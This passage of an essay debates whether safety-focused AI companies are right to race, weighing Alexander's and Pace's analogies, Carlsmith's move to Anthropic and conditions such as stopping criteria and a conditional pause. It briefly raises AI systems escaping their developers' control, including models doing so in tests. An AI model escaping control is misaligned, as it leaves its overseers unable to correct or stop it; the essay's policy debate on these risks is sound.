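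Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, disputes the claim that companies warn about AI only to promote their products or keep out competitors. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half of them saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Many company leaders also gave the same warnings before they had companies, and some before they worked in the industry.

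This is strong evidence that the warnings are sincere. It doesn't show that the leaders are right to build AI themselves, because a person can honestly believe that AI is dangerous and still be biased about who should control it. Nobody can easily measure whether a worse company would fill the gap, how much worse it would be, or how much another competitor speeds up the race, and wishful thinking can affect all three estimates. Altman's solution to the danger he saw in Google was an organisation he would help run, and Anthropic's founders likewise concluded that the world needed a safety laboratory run by them.

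Having a motive to believe something doesn't make it false, and critics have motives too. Campaigners raise money and writers gain readers by warning of disaster. It makes sense to give less weight to what interested people say about themselves and more to what outsiders can check.

### Ukraine, cartels and doomsday devices

Alexander defends careful companies in the AI race with four comparisons, which Pace quotes in full. He thinks both of America's main parties are bad, but he supports the Democrats as the lesser evil and wouldn't ask them to drop out and let the Republicans win. He hates war, but wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender or its soldiers to desert. He would like a world without nuclear weapons, but doesn't think a country should give up its own while its enemies keep theirs. He wishes nobody used Twitter, but he stays because bad people would dominate the debate if the good ones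 left.

Pace answers with four comparisons of his own.

- Drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government. A group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. If the government stops the cartels, should it reward the citizens or arrest them too?
- A country called Badistan is secretly building enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction and so seize power. Thirdistan starts doing the same in order to get there first. If a stronger country stops Badistan, should it reward Thirdistan or punish it?
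- People are so addicted to a new social network that many are dying. A rival company builds an equally deadly one, and plans to make it safe once everybody has joined. Should a decent person join it or condemn both?
- A company that works on AI safety decides to build a doomsday device, because its staff are more upstanding than those of the company already building one. Should an employee stay?

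The two sets of comparisons differ in where the danger comes from. A Ukrainian victory wouldn't itself put the rest of the world at risk of extinction, but in Pace's examples, the better side is building something that could be as deadly as what it is trying to stop. Pace's comparisons therefore fit better if the main danger is losing control of AI, since a careful developer's system could also escape. Alexander's fit better if developers can control AI and the main danger is what a bad owner would do with it.

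Pace makes his first two cases easier by assuming that someone has already stopped the worse side. Once the cartels are in prison, the armed citizens have no excuse. Nobody has stopped the less careful AI developers, and no government yet has the power to stop all of them. But Alexander's examples also differ from the AI case, because Ukraine did not start an arms race to win it, and keeping existing weapons is different from building the first ones. A closer comparison might be a country that builds a new kind of bomb before its enemy does, knowing that either country's bomb has a one-in-ten chance of going off by itself and killing everyone. Many people who reject unilateral disarmament would hesitate to build that bomb.

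### Why Carlsmith joined Anthropic

Carlsmith faced this question personally when he left Open Philanthropy in November 2025 to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. He had studied the dangers of AI at the foundation for nearly seven years. He wrote at the time that companies like Anthropic were building something with at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's entire future. He thought Anthropic itself might cause the disaster, and that "everyone who chooses to work there should face this fact directly".

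He doesn't think medical or economic benefits justify the risk. He argues that even a selfish person would probably do better to wait at least a few years while researchers learned more about safety. He also thinks no company has an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe. The best plan he knows of is to get lucky or to have weaker AI solve the problem, very quickly and under commercial pressure. In his view, only the possibility that someone else will build superintelligence can justify trying to build it, and a wiser world wouldn't allow any company to try.

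Carlsmith went to Anthropic because he believes it probably does more good than harm, since a leading company can study the most capable models, show the public what is dangerous about them and support good regulation. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He admits that this thought experiment can mislead, because Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing something else, which might do more good. Employees normally strengthen whatever their organisation is already doing, but he thinks some can do good even inside a harmful one if their own work pushes in the right direction.

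One commenter found it "incredible" that Carlsmith's post read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic but ended with him going there. The commenter thought he had ignored the option of opposing the company from outside, for example by working for an international treaty. Another replied that Carlsmith simply judged the arguments differently. Carlsmith did discuss the idea that safety-minded people should concentrate on restraining AI. He answered that a pause is mostly useful for gaining time to make AI safe, so somebody has to do that work, and that people inside companies can also help bring about restraint.

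Carlsmith's pay raises another problem. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why he was comfortable accepting Anthropic shares. The commenter argued that someone who helps judge whether a model is safe shouldn't stand to lose a fortune if the answer is no. Carlsmith had said he would arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value, but he acknowledged that some risk of bias remained. Refusing the shares would have reduced that risk further.

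He negotiated the right to publish his views on AI without Anthropic's approval, except when writing about his own work there, and said that losing that freedom would be a strong reason to leave. He also warned against relying on Anthropic to do the right thing when doing so would seriously hurt its business. Three months after he was due to start, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause.

Coxon resigned from the same company ten months after Carlsmith's announcement. A person could consistently think both choices were right, since Coxon had worked on making models more capable and Carlsmith went to work on how models behave.

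### What both sides could accept

Alexander, Carlsmith and most of their critics would like all developers to hold back together. They disagree about what a careful developer may do until that happens. Such a developer could narrow the disagreement considerably by accepting a few conditions.

A company that builds dangerous AI on the grounds that someone worse otherwise would should let outsiders test its reasons for racing. For instance, before releasing a model, it could publish a forecast of how soon rivals will match it, and evaluators could later check whether the release made those rivals speed up. Evaluators could also run the same safety tests on the company and the rivals likely to replace it, and keep a list of the promises the company has broken. They shouldn't own shares in any AI company, and the company shouldn't be able to redact their conclusions on these points the way Anthropic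 redacted much of METR's evidence about Anthropic's rate of progress.

A company that builds dangerous AI for this reason should also say in advance when it would stop. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should leave the race and work on advocacy or on safety research that it gives away. He wishes he were more confident that it would. One commenter asked what conditions would make leaving the right decision, and another wondered whether investors would replace Amodei with someone who put profit first. The conditions should be events that outsiders could recognise. For example, the company might agree to stop if its safeguards became weaker than those of its likely replacement, if its models repeatedly escaped its control in tests, or if its main rivals accepted a pause that inspectors could check. People with no financial stake in the company should decide whether any of these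 had happened.

Finally, the company should work for joint restraint even if that means losing its lead. Supporting only the rules it already follows is little evidence that it would. Irving proposes a conditional pause, which would be a better test because the company would stop first and resume only if nobody followed. Under this proposal, the company would first define the pause itself, then work with other companies and governments to strengthen the definition. Even a failed pause would provide evidence about whether rivals are as determined to race as the company says.

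To meet Buterin's objection, the company would have to excuse any rival that met the same conditions. If a Chinese laboratory passed the same tests, said publicly when it would stop and offered to pause, an American company that had defended itself with this reasoning could hardly call the laboratory reckless for continuing.

Some critics would still object. Yudkowsky thinks no developer could race carefully enough. People who think the public must consent to the risk would want elected governments to set the conditions and have the power to enforce them.
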